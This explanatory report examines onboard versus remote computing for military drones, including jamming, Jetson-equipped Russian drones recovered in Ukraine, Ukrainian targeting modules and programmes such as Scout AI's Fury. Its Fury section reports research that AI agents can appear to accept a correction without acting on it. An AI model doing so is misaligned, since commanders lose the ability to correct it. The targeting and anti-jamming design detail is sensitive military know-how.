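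A scheduling program on the drone decided where to process each image, how much to compress it and whether to request the distance estimate. It based these decisions on the bandwidth, the steering angle and the recent risk of collision. The program needed less than a thousandth of the navigation network's calculations. When bandwidth fell during one simulated flight, it moved work back to the drone or compressed the images more heavily.

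The drone called the cloud model when the collision risk jumped during a sharp turn, or when two distance estimates in a row showed an obstacle straight ahead. It hovered while waiting, so a slow answer could not make it crash. In one case, the drone had flown into bushes beside a road. The cloud model turned it 120 degrees to the right, checked a new image, moved it 2 metres to the right, and then turned it 10 degrees to the left.

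CoDrone flew 40% further on average than the methods it was compared with. It also flew up to 62 metres further on average with the cloud model's help than when the researchers had it hover for a set time without asking for help. All the flights were simulated, with bandwidth records from an old 3G phone network and five flights per setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The low bandwidth of a 3G network was enough for a drone that needed the largest model only occasionally. An aircraft that cannot hover would have to circle while it waited for the model's response.

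### Sending a plan instead of images

A written plan is much smaller than an image. At about four characters per token, a 200-token plan is 6,400 bits, which the 100-kilobit field radio can send in 0.06 seconds. Even a link a hundred times slower would need only about 6 seconds. The drone also has to send the model a report of the situation, but a list of what it has found and where is similarly short. In the Turkish trial, data about the drone's position and condition used 0.08 megabits per second, a seventieth of what the video used.

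*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system that lets almost any large language model command a drone over the internet, provided the drone uses MAVLink, the messaging standard of most open-source drones. The model chooses from 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a set of coordinates. It receives the drone's position, speed and condition, but no images. The drone runs its own flight control, so it remains stable whatever happens to the link.

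The main tests used eleven models or model settings, which typically took 0.65 to 3.05 seconds to decide each step. In simulation, eight of the eleven completed at least 90% of their attempts at six short missions with one common type of flight software, and seven did so with another. Six models also flew real drones inside netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

Long missions went less well. Six of nine attempts failed when a model had to supervise a survey with 16 waypoints. The models had no clock and were bad at waiting. The most common failure across all the tests was sending the next command before the drone had arrived. Faults in the researchers' software caused many of the other failures.

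The system did much better when it stored the whole plan on the drone. In one simulated 38-minute flight, the researchers disconnected the controlling program for four minutes, and the drone carried on and completed all its tasks. That program was a fixed script with no language model, and the drone's own radio link stayed up. The result still shows why a drone can keep following a stored plan after losing the connection that delivered it.

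A weak or occasional link can therefore deliver much of a large model's planning to a drone. The drone's memory doesn't limit the size of that model, which could have trillions of parameters. The drone does lose detail, however. If its small detector overlooks a blocked bridge or labels an ambulance as a truck, the remote planner works from the mistake. Sending an occasional image of something the detector is unsure about would help, and each image would take 8 seconds over the field radio.

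### What breaks a link and what keeps it going

Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills and buildings block them. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise. It does not need to be more powerful than the operator's transmitter if it is much closer to the drone, as it often is when a drone flies towards an enemy. None of the link tests above included deliberate jamming, so their results apply more to delivery drones and robots than to weapons.

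Radio noise does not affect a link through an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. Fibre has ample bandwidth for video, and over 20 kilometres the cable itself adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip. While the cable is intact, a cheap drone can use as large a computer as its operators have. However, the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable can snag or break.

With a satellite terminal, distance no longer limits the link, and most hills don't block it. The antenna points upwards, which makes jamming from the ground harder but not impossible. Even the smallest standard Starlink dish weighs about as much as the 1-kilogram quadcopter in the earlier calculations, so it suits larger drones and vehicles. The satellite company can also cut off the service.

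Drones can relay a message from one to another until it reaches one with a good connection. Nguyen, Truong and Le (2026), in *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms*, combine such a network with a mobile ground station near the drones. In their example of a search for wildfire survivors, a large model at the station assigns areas to the drones, and each drone plans its own route. Relays extend the range, but each one adds some delay and another possible point of failure.

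Placing the computer in a nearby vehicle shortens the link and removes the need for a data centre. The earlier calculations showed that a T5000 there could serve a group of cheaper drones. Mehmood and colleagues also tested a private 5G network, built with open-source software, with all its equipment near the drone. It carried video at 14.6 megabits per second with a delay of 43 milliseconds, both better than on the public network, although no other users were competing for it. Assessments of what a group of drones can do should therefore count the computers in its support vehicles too.

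### Control through the link

A machine that depends on a link to a data centre can be stopped by several parties. Its owner can disconnect it, a cloud company can refuse to serve it, and a defender can jam the link. The data centre can also keep records of the machine's requests. This is part of the appeal of supplying military AI only through the cloud, though people dispute how much protection that gives.

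Jamming gives designers a reason to build machines that need no link. For places such as "adversarial regions", Nguyen and colleagues recommend running small language models on the drones, without outside support. They add that this setup needs careful safeguards because people can oversee it less.

A machine may keep operating after it loses its link. Drone flight software can respond by hovering, returning home or continuing a stored mission. If the designer has chosen the last option, jamming cuts off the human supervisor and any large remote model that was checking the targets, but the drone still has its detector and its last instructions. The response to a lost link can therefore matter more for safety than the size of the onboard computer.

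A weapon maker troubled by jamming would probably move control of the attack onboard first, because detecting targets takes little computing. Jamming therefore encourages autonomous engagement. Open-ended planning can stay on a large remote computer as long as an occasional message gets through.

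## Evidence from weapons used in Ukraine

Jamming covers much of the front in Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators have recovered several Russian weapons with onboard computers, and these wrecks are some of the best public evidence of how much computing an autonomous attack needs.

### What a wreck can show

If a recovered drone has neither an antenna nor a spool of optical fibre, nobody steered it by radio or cable. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone can fly to stored coordinates with decades-old autopilot technology, so the missing parts alone don't show that it was an autonomous weapon. Flying to stored coordinates doesn't require an Nvidia Jetson computer, so finding one along with a camera suggests that the drone used images for navigation, targeting or both.

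The software stored on a captured module can show what the module did, if investigators can read it. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks. Investigators may therefore learn little about what a captured Ukrainian module did.

Wrecks are poor evidence of how often a system works. A drone that hits its target usually destroys itself, so the intact ones are mostly failures. They also give little evidence of what people decided before launch, such as whether an operator picked one fuel tank or let the drone attack any in the area. With no data link, there may be no video or operator's log to show this either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) raises this as a problem for anyone checking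 whether an attack was lawful.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers, killed three civilians near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published investigators' findings on 24 August.

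Operators had sent the drone towards the filling station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times article, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, and the module from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted. It held terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target to attack.

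The code is the strongest part of this evidence. The missing antennas and radio silence would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates, and the terrain images would fit one that used its camera only to navigate. But a program for recognising propane tanks is hard to explain unless the drone was meant to find them.

Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the company denied selling the modules in Russia. It acknowledged that resellers offer them widely and said it could not track each one.

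The attribution still depends heavily on Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. They showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, each containing an Nvidia module, but the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was, but this does not establish what the hardware did on 6 July.

It is also uncertain how much of the targeting was automated. If an operator had selected the tanks at that station, the Pentagon might class the drone as semi-autonomous, but under its definition the drone was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it found. The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon probably covers both cases.

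*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths are the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her April 2026 report on Russia had already mentioned civilian casualties from another autonomous drone, the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or the evidence for them was weaker.

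A few hundred dollars' worth of computing was apparently enough for autonomous engagement. The computing module had to match terrain and recognise one kind of object. A Jetson from 2017 was already fast enough to run a small detector on live video.

The crash does not prove that the computer was too weak to avoid the building, because the Molniya's software, its camera or its inability to stop in mid-air may have been to blame. Wu and colleagues flew a drone that steered around obstacles using an Orin NX, though that drone was slower and could hover. The Molniya's limited abilities did not make it harmless. It missed the tanks and killed people it had not been aiming at, and a detector trained to find propane tanks does not help a drone avoid bystanders.

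Russia appears to be using such attacks to improve the system. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. Test flights of AI-guided Molniyas began in May, and local officials told the Times that the tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. According to the acting mayor, Russian drones hit filling stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. That count includes drones of every kind, so it does not show how often the autonomous ones succeed.

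### Jetson modules in other Russian weapons

The Molniya was at least the fourth type of Russian weapon in which Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin, after the V2U, the MS001 (a variant of the Shahed long-range drone) and the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile.

The V2U is the best-documented of the earlier weapons. It has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, flies for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. Its Jetson computer navigates by comparing live camera frames with stored pictures of the ground, which need little storage. A strip of land 80 kilometres long and 10 wide, at one greyscale pixel per square metre, takes up 0.8 GB before compression.

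*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes what was probably the same drone. It had a Jetson computer, a laser rangefinder and more than 100 GB of storage. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another. The drone reportedly selected its own targets and could strike without human authorisation.

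Bondar's April report for CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, is more cautious and calls the V2U "likely" fully autonomous, based on its missing radio parts, its onboard computer and its behaviour in combat. In some V2U flights, a person had picked the objective and the software handled only the final approach.

The public evidence on the Monochrome missile is little more than the module itself. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced the find on 12 August and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Markings on the module date it to March 2025, after the West had restricted exports to Russia. Whether controls on such small modules can work depends as much on verification as on trade.

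The Shahed is a good reason to be cautious about inferring what a drone can do from its chip alone. One variant carried a Jetson before the Molniya did, yet in a September 2026 interview Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, still described Shaheds that identify targets with neural networks as a future development. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he also said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using AI drones.

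### The ten quadcopters

An earlier claim of autonomous killing, which concerns Ukrainian drones, has much weaker evidence. Matthew Sparkes reported it in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, in an article titled *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

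Kokhanovskyy said that the Ukrainian military had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video. Piloted drones later checked and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

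So nobody watched the quadcopters choose or hit anything. Something else could have killed the soldiers, because the front line had a lot of artillery and many other drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially forbids autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants that rule changed, and he also has a commercial interest because he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

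Retellings have made the claim sound more certain than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote two days later that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, though the manufacturer was the only source for them. The date of the test is also uncertain. "Two years ago" means about mid-2024, but Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which was mainly in 2023.

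None of these accounts identifies the quadcopters' computers, so the test provides little evidence about how much computing was needed. The test was also done only once. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* attributes the lack of progress since then to "existing limitations", which could mean technical problems or the government's ban.

### Small models for cheap chips

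Far more Ukrainian drones use onboard AI to follow a target that a person has chosen than use it to choose targets. The CSIS study of Ukraine, based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, found that developers deliberately train small models on small datasets. The models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage or equipment.

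The Defence Ministry's Avengers team, which analyses drone footage on the ground, found that specialised models were also more accurate than a single general one. Each of its models handles one kind of footage, such as video from a particular type of drone. The team keeps a large labelled dataset from which drone makers can request only the footage that matches their camera and flying height.

Separate models on the drone handle recognition, tracking and satellite-free navigation. Companies sell these functions as modules that fit many types of drone and are often smaller than a bar of soap.

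One such module, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100 with its camera and computer. The pilot flies the drone until a truck comes into view, then flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. From then on, one program tracks the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network updates the truck's outline as it moves.

The handover avoids the most common kind of jamming. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, so the onboard computer only has to track the target for that long.

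A more expensive design can take over earlier. The Ukrainian company ZIR says its module finds infantry, cars, trucks and tanks by itself, locks on from 1 kilometre away and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. The company is working towards a drone that searches an assigned zone and attacks without any communication.

In Ukraine's guidance modules, assisted and autonomous attack differ mainly in whether the pilot or a detector selects the target. The tracking and flying programs can work the same way in either case. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it already had such detectors running on very cheap hardware. Ukraine's practice of leaving target selection to a person is therefore partly a policy, and moving to autonomous attack may not require a stronger chip.

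### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. They also said that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is roughly consistent with the hit rates, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

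The Fourth Law reports a similar figure from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary data. The company says its module generally multiplies the success rate by two to five and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. If a drone costs a fifth more and hits four times as often, each hit costs 70% less, which is a strong reason to fit the module whatever its other faults.

These figures come from interviews and sellers, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial. The gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts skilled operators' success rate without guidance at 30–50%, so guidance would multiply their rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. A hit can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not destroy a tank.

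Most importantly, the rates describe drones following targets that people had selected. They do not measure how often a drone picks the right target by itself, and no comparable figure exists for the V2U or the autonomous Molniya.

### Which limits come from computing

Several people close to the industry have argued that hardware prevents full autonomy. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, an October 2025 summary of a Kyiv Independent investigation, attributes this to the computers that small drones can carry. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, said in it that even Tesla, with enormous resources and ten years of work, had not made a self-driving car that people could be sure of.

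The Tesla comparison partly weakens the hardware argument. A car can carry a much larger computer than a quadcopter, so if Tesla still struggled, something besides computing power was holding it back. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, thought that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

Reports from the front in 2025 also described poor performance. One manufacturer told Ukrainian media that the technology was "raw", that drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Stepanenko also describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones partly because these did not depend on better machine vision.

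These complaints have different causes, and a better onboard computer would fix only some of them. The sorting below is partly inference.

| Limit | Main cause | Would a better onboard computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise a vehicle at 500 m | Cheap wide-angle cameras | Only with a better camera |
| Loses moving targets or swerves to the wrong object | Tracking software, sometimes processing speed | Probably |
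| Attacks decoys | Training data and sensors | Somewhat |
| Fails in fog, rain or darkness | Sensors | Very little |
| Cannot tell a soldier from a civilian | Image detail, data and the difficulty of the judgement | Somewhat |
| Short flights | Batteries and airframe | No, it would use more power |

The camera limits how far away a drone can recognise a target. At 500 metres, an analogue camera with 720 pixels across a 120-degree view covers a width of about 1,730 metres, so a 7-metre tank seen from the side is only 3 pixels long, too few for any model to identify it. With a digital camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, the tank would be 23 pixels long at the same distance and 12 at 1 kilometre, which may be why CSIS reports average recognition ranges of 1 kilometre in combat.

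Better cameras need more computing. The digital picture has about five times as many pixels, so a detector that processes all of them does about five times as many calculations. A Jetson can handle that easily, but the chip in a $70 module might not. Both the camera and the computer therefore limit recognition in the cheapest drones.

Telling people apart is a more serious problem. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on Ukrainian footage could distinguish a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Ukraine had more than 2 million hours of combat video by then, but much of it came from cheap analogue cameras. A larger model might use clues such as a weapon or the way a group moves, if the camera captured them. It would not help much in recognizing someone who has just surrendered, because the picture alone may not show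 the surrender.

The onboard computer has little effect on flight time. An Orin module running at 15 watts uses 15 watt-hours in an hour, a modest share of the battery on an aircraft large enough to carry a 3-kilogram warhead. One version of the Russian drone that Stepanenko describes has a petrol engine, which extends its range from 80 kilometres to more than 100 without changing its computing power.

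Ukraine also does not use some autonomy that its hardware might allow. It does not let long-range drones choose their own targets, because these drones spend so long over Russian cities.

The amount of planning people do before a launch is clearer evidence of the compute limit. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, told CSIS that analysts write a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, covering the flight minute by minute. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An onboard computer can follow that route and compare the ground with stored images, but people have already chosen the target, the arrival time and the path around the defences. Nothing recovered so far suggests that a drone on either side made those decisions itself.

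## Evidence from military programmes and demonstrations

Armed forces are paying for weapons that would do more of their own planning than any weapon recovered in Ukraine. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that want contracts and officials who want funding. A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once, and often shows which decisions its designers assigned to each computer. It rarely shows how often the system fails, because the company chooses the place, the target and the run it publishes. Budgets and orders are good evidence of what armed forces want, but they often pay for development long before anyone has a reliable product.

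### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, makes Fury, a set of AI models for controlling military vehicles and drones. In February 2026 the company published a video of Fury carrying out an attack in central California. According to TechSpot, someone entered a command, an off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint and released drones, and one of the drones blew up an unarmed truck. The system divided the decisions among several layers.

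| Layer | Where it ran | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Control interface | The objective, and whether to approve the plan |
| Model with over 100 billion parameters | Secure cloud or a local computer | Which machine did what and in what order, and when to change the plan |
| Models with about 10 billion parameters | Ground vehicle and drones | How each machine carried out its task |
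| Driving and flight software | Ground vehicle and drones | Steering and stability |

Scout AI (2026) says that the large model gave each machine its task in ordinary language. When one drone found the truck, the model redirected the others, and after the strike it assessed the damage. The software can command vehicles from different makers because it reads their technical documentation and writes instructions in the format each accepts. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that the software leaves the existing flight controllers unchanged.

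According to Scout AI, the commander approved the plan before it began and could supervise throughout. TechSpot adds that nobody intervened during the attack and that software cleared the drone to detonate. Whether the system met the American definition of an autonomous weapon would therefore depend on whether the commander or the machines chose that particular truck.

The layout avoids the computing limit on a single drone because only the small model has to fit on board. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 5 GB, and a 16 GB Orin NX could run it at up to 20 tokens per second. A 100-billion-parameter model needs 50 GB, far more than that module has.

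The large model doesn't need a data centre either. The investment research firm Sacra reports that it can run on an on-site computer with no outside connection. Scout AI didn't name the hardware in its announcement, but a Jetson T5000 can hold a model of up to about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits. If a 100-billion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, the T5000 could produce about 5 tokens per second, so a 200-token plan would take 37 seconds. That is slow but good enough for assigning tasks, and a mixture-of-experts model would be much faster.

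The planner could therefore be carried in a ground vehicle a few kilometres behind the drones. Jamming the link to a distant data centre would then have no effect. An enemy would have to jam the shorter link between the vehicle and the drones, and even if that worked, each drone would still have its own 10-billion-parameter model and its last orders.

Scout AI claims that Fury works with poor communications, but its announcement describes no test under jamming. The large model uses live video from the drones, and a weak link would probably cut off that video well before it blocked the model's short written orders.

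The announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts, so no success rate can be calculated from the film. The company estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told reporters that the reliability of such models is hard to verify. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* raised the possibility that a system could generate a plan detached from reality and persist in carrying it out.

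In work reported by Defense One (2026), researchers argue that an AI agent can misinterpret an instruction, unlike a drone that follows waypoints. They say the agent can also appear to accept a correction without acting on it, and that armed forces have no good way to detect this. Adding a large planner therefore creates kinds of failure that a simpler drone doesn't have.

Defense One also describes a paper in which agents built on well-known language models refused about 98% of military commands. Those refusals come from training, not from limited computing power, and a developer can probably remove them with more training. Scout AI retrains general-purpose models for military planning.

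Investors have so far spent more on Scout AI than the Pentagon has. The company raised $100 million in April 2026, having won $11 million of Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to Intelligence Community News. Scout AI (2025) announced a contract to fit Fury to the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicles over 16 months, which would run until about the end of 2026. The Army may then buy up to $150 million worth of units. A large order would be stronger evidence than the film, because soldiers would have been able to try the vehicles first.

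### The Scaleout drone

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), from the Swedish company Scaleout, describes a drone that searched for military vehicles, chose one and pursued it. No operator was involved in the pursuit, and the drone used no remote planner or other outside computer. It carried a Jetson Orin Nano, one of Nvidia's smallest current modules. Its detector, YOLOv8 Nano, has about 3 million parameters, roughly one three-thousandth as many as the models on Scout AI's drones.

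The drone looked for three kinds of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. After recognising one, it estimated the distance from the size of the vehicle in the picture:

distance = real length × focal length (in pixels) ÷ length in the image (in pixels)

If a 12-metre launcher spans 60 pixels in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is 200 metres away. Single estimates in the field tests were wrong by 0.5–5%, or up to 10 metres at that distance. The software averaged successive estimates, giving more weight to those with higher detection confidence, and the result came within 1–2 metres of the true position.

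If the drone saw several vehicles, it ranked them with a weighted score based on factors such as vehicle type, the number of sightings and the detector's confidence. People set the criteria before the flight. If the chosen vehicle disappeared from view, the drone flew to the vehicle's last known position and kept looking. Once it found the vehicle again, a simple control program corrected the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second. Each image took about 30 milliseconds to process, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 60 centimetres.

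Scaleout reports that the whole sequence worked on one drone at −18°C, although heavy fog impaired detection. The drone pursued the target steadily, even when the target moved or the detector briefly lost it. The company doesn't say how many flights it made, how often the drone picked the right vehicle or whether it ever hit one. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) has a headline about drones that "pick and bomb targets", but Scaleout itself describes only detection and pursuit.

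Parts of Scaleout's description also make the test sound more dramatic than it was. It places the mission "deep in the Swedish arctic", but the test took place in Karlskoga, about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. It also says the drone flew without "GPS-assisted handholding", yet lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so the drone was probably still using satellite positioning. Flying where an enemy jams satellite signals would be a harder test.

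Even so, the demonstration fits the evidence from Ukraine. Choosing among vehicles and steering towards one requires a small detector, some geometry and a list of priorities. The Scaleout drone could not have worked out that a radar vehicle mattered, so its developers supplied that information as a score. It also could not have planned to wait for the vehicle at a crossroads. The Fury demonstration is more relevant to open-ended planning, but its most demanding part ran on a larger computer elsewhere.

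### American programmes

Drone Dominance, the largest American programme, requires the least computing. It aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones, mostly one-way attack drones, by 2027. The Pentagon selects them in contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing models. The British company Skycutter won the first, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered 30,000 drones, which manufacturers were delivering by June, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

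The second Gauntlet, a contest in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, took place in Colorado in late summer 2026. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers. All 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first contest reached 10.

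Officials advertised results on range, price and a more American supply chain, none of which measures how well a drone recognises a target by itself. Cost also discourages putting a powerful computer on every drone in a large fleet. Fitting an Orin NX to 200,000 drones would cost about $200 million at Nvidia's July 2026 price, compared with $10–20 million for Ukrainian-style guidance modules at $50 to $100 each.

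One way to save that money is to keep the computer off the drone, so that it is not lost with the aircraft. The American manufacturer AeroVironment sells a computer with Nvidia chips that a soldier wears. It classifies objects in a drone's video and builds 3D maps, without any change to a basic drone. The soldier can use the same computer with one drone after another, but a drone loses these abilities if it loses its link to the computer.

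Drones in such numbers also need more pilots than any army has. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that lets one person command a mixed group of air, ground and sea drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for a software layer that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for the machines. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that any service member should be able to give orders in plain English, without pilot training. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the prize as a move beyond buying drones in bulk.

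A program at the operator's position can turn the spoken order into text or code and send the drones only the short result, so none of this requires a language model on the drones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model would do only this translation for two of the competitors and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. According to DroneDJ (2026), several people familiar with the contest wanted all generative AI in the contest limited to translation.

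Coordination is harder to handle off the drones. NextGenDefense says the software must also combine data from the whole fleet in real time. Without a dependable link, the drones would have to do some of that themselves. Fury's large model also writes the plan and revises it during the mission, which goes beyond translation. TechSpot reported that Scout AI was competing for a contract to control swarms. The same kind of product can therefore use a language model for anything from translation to mission planning, and the drones' own hardware has little influence on which role the model gets.

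The Pentagon's drone swarm contest has run longer than the six months reported in TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress but no winners. It will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). TechRadar noted that true swarming remained largely unproven in combat, and a prize contest won't show whether it works there.

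The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen are jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the first of them, while six other companies are competing to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Anduril's aircraft, Fury, is unrelated to Scout AI's software of the same name. Buying the software separately lets the Air Force change it later, which gives the designers a reason to install more computing than the first version needs.

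A jet engine can usually drive a generator of several kilowatts, which is enough to power an onboard computer, and a $4,999 module is a trivial part of a combat aircraft's price. But a jet's speed leaves less time for computation. At 250 metres per second, a jet would fly 6.4 kilometres while a T5000 generated 200 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. An H100 data-centre chip, which a jet could power, would cut that distance to about 500 metres.

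The Pentagon now wants to bring its scattered drone efforts together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the command on 30 September 2026 and that a four-star officer will lead it. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up, but the command needs legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version.

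As Vincent describes them, neither plan requires onboard computing or limits it. The command's approved mission stresses quantity, low cost and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it uses up. That goal favours cheap computers on expendable drones, but not drones without computers.

### China and Russia

The evidence on China comes mostly from patents, research papers, tenders and arms makers' publicity. Reuters collected much of it in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025). In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 km/h on support missions. Norinco said the vehicle used DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Reuters also found that Beihang University, which does military aviation research, had applied to patent a way of using DeepSeek to improve a drone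 swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

These documents show clearly that Chinese developers want to put open-weight models in military machines, but they don't show how far the work has progressed. A university can patent a method without testing it in flight, and a tender describes something the buyer doesn't yet have.

The name "DeepSeek" is also weak evidence of how powerful a vehicle's computer is. The full DeepSeek-R1, the company's best-known model when Norinco unveiled the P60, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 336 GB at 4 bits. Running it would need several large chips, which a vehicle could carry. DeepSeek also released distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest of which would fit on almost any Jetson. The P60 might also have used a model on a remote server. R1 processes text, not camera images, so other software almost certainly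 did the driving, and the language model more likely interpreted orders or helped to plan.

Open weights matter here because nobody can cut off access to them. A Chinese laboratory, or a small company anywhere, can download an open-weight model, shrink it and retrain it for a machine that never contacts the developer. The recovered Jetson modules are better evidence of what Russia does in practice than any announced programme, and they suggest that it uses onboard computing mainly for navigation and target recognition.

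### Computing by size and price of machine

Across these programmes, onboard computing tracks a machine's size and price more closely than how dangerous it is. Small drones that buyers expect to lose run small detectors or rely on a computer elsewhere. Ground vehicles and jets have enough power to run models tens or hundreds of times larger, and their price makes even an expensive computing module affordable. The computers in most of these machines are secret, so this pattern rests partly on the earlier calculations of power and memory.

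For an expendable drone, the useful measure is what each hit costs:

cost per hit = cost of drone and computer ÷ share of drones that hit

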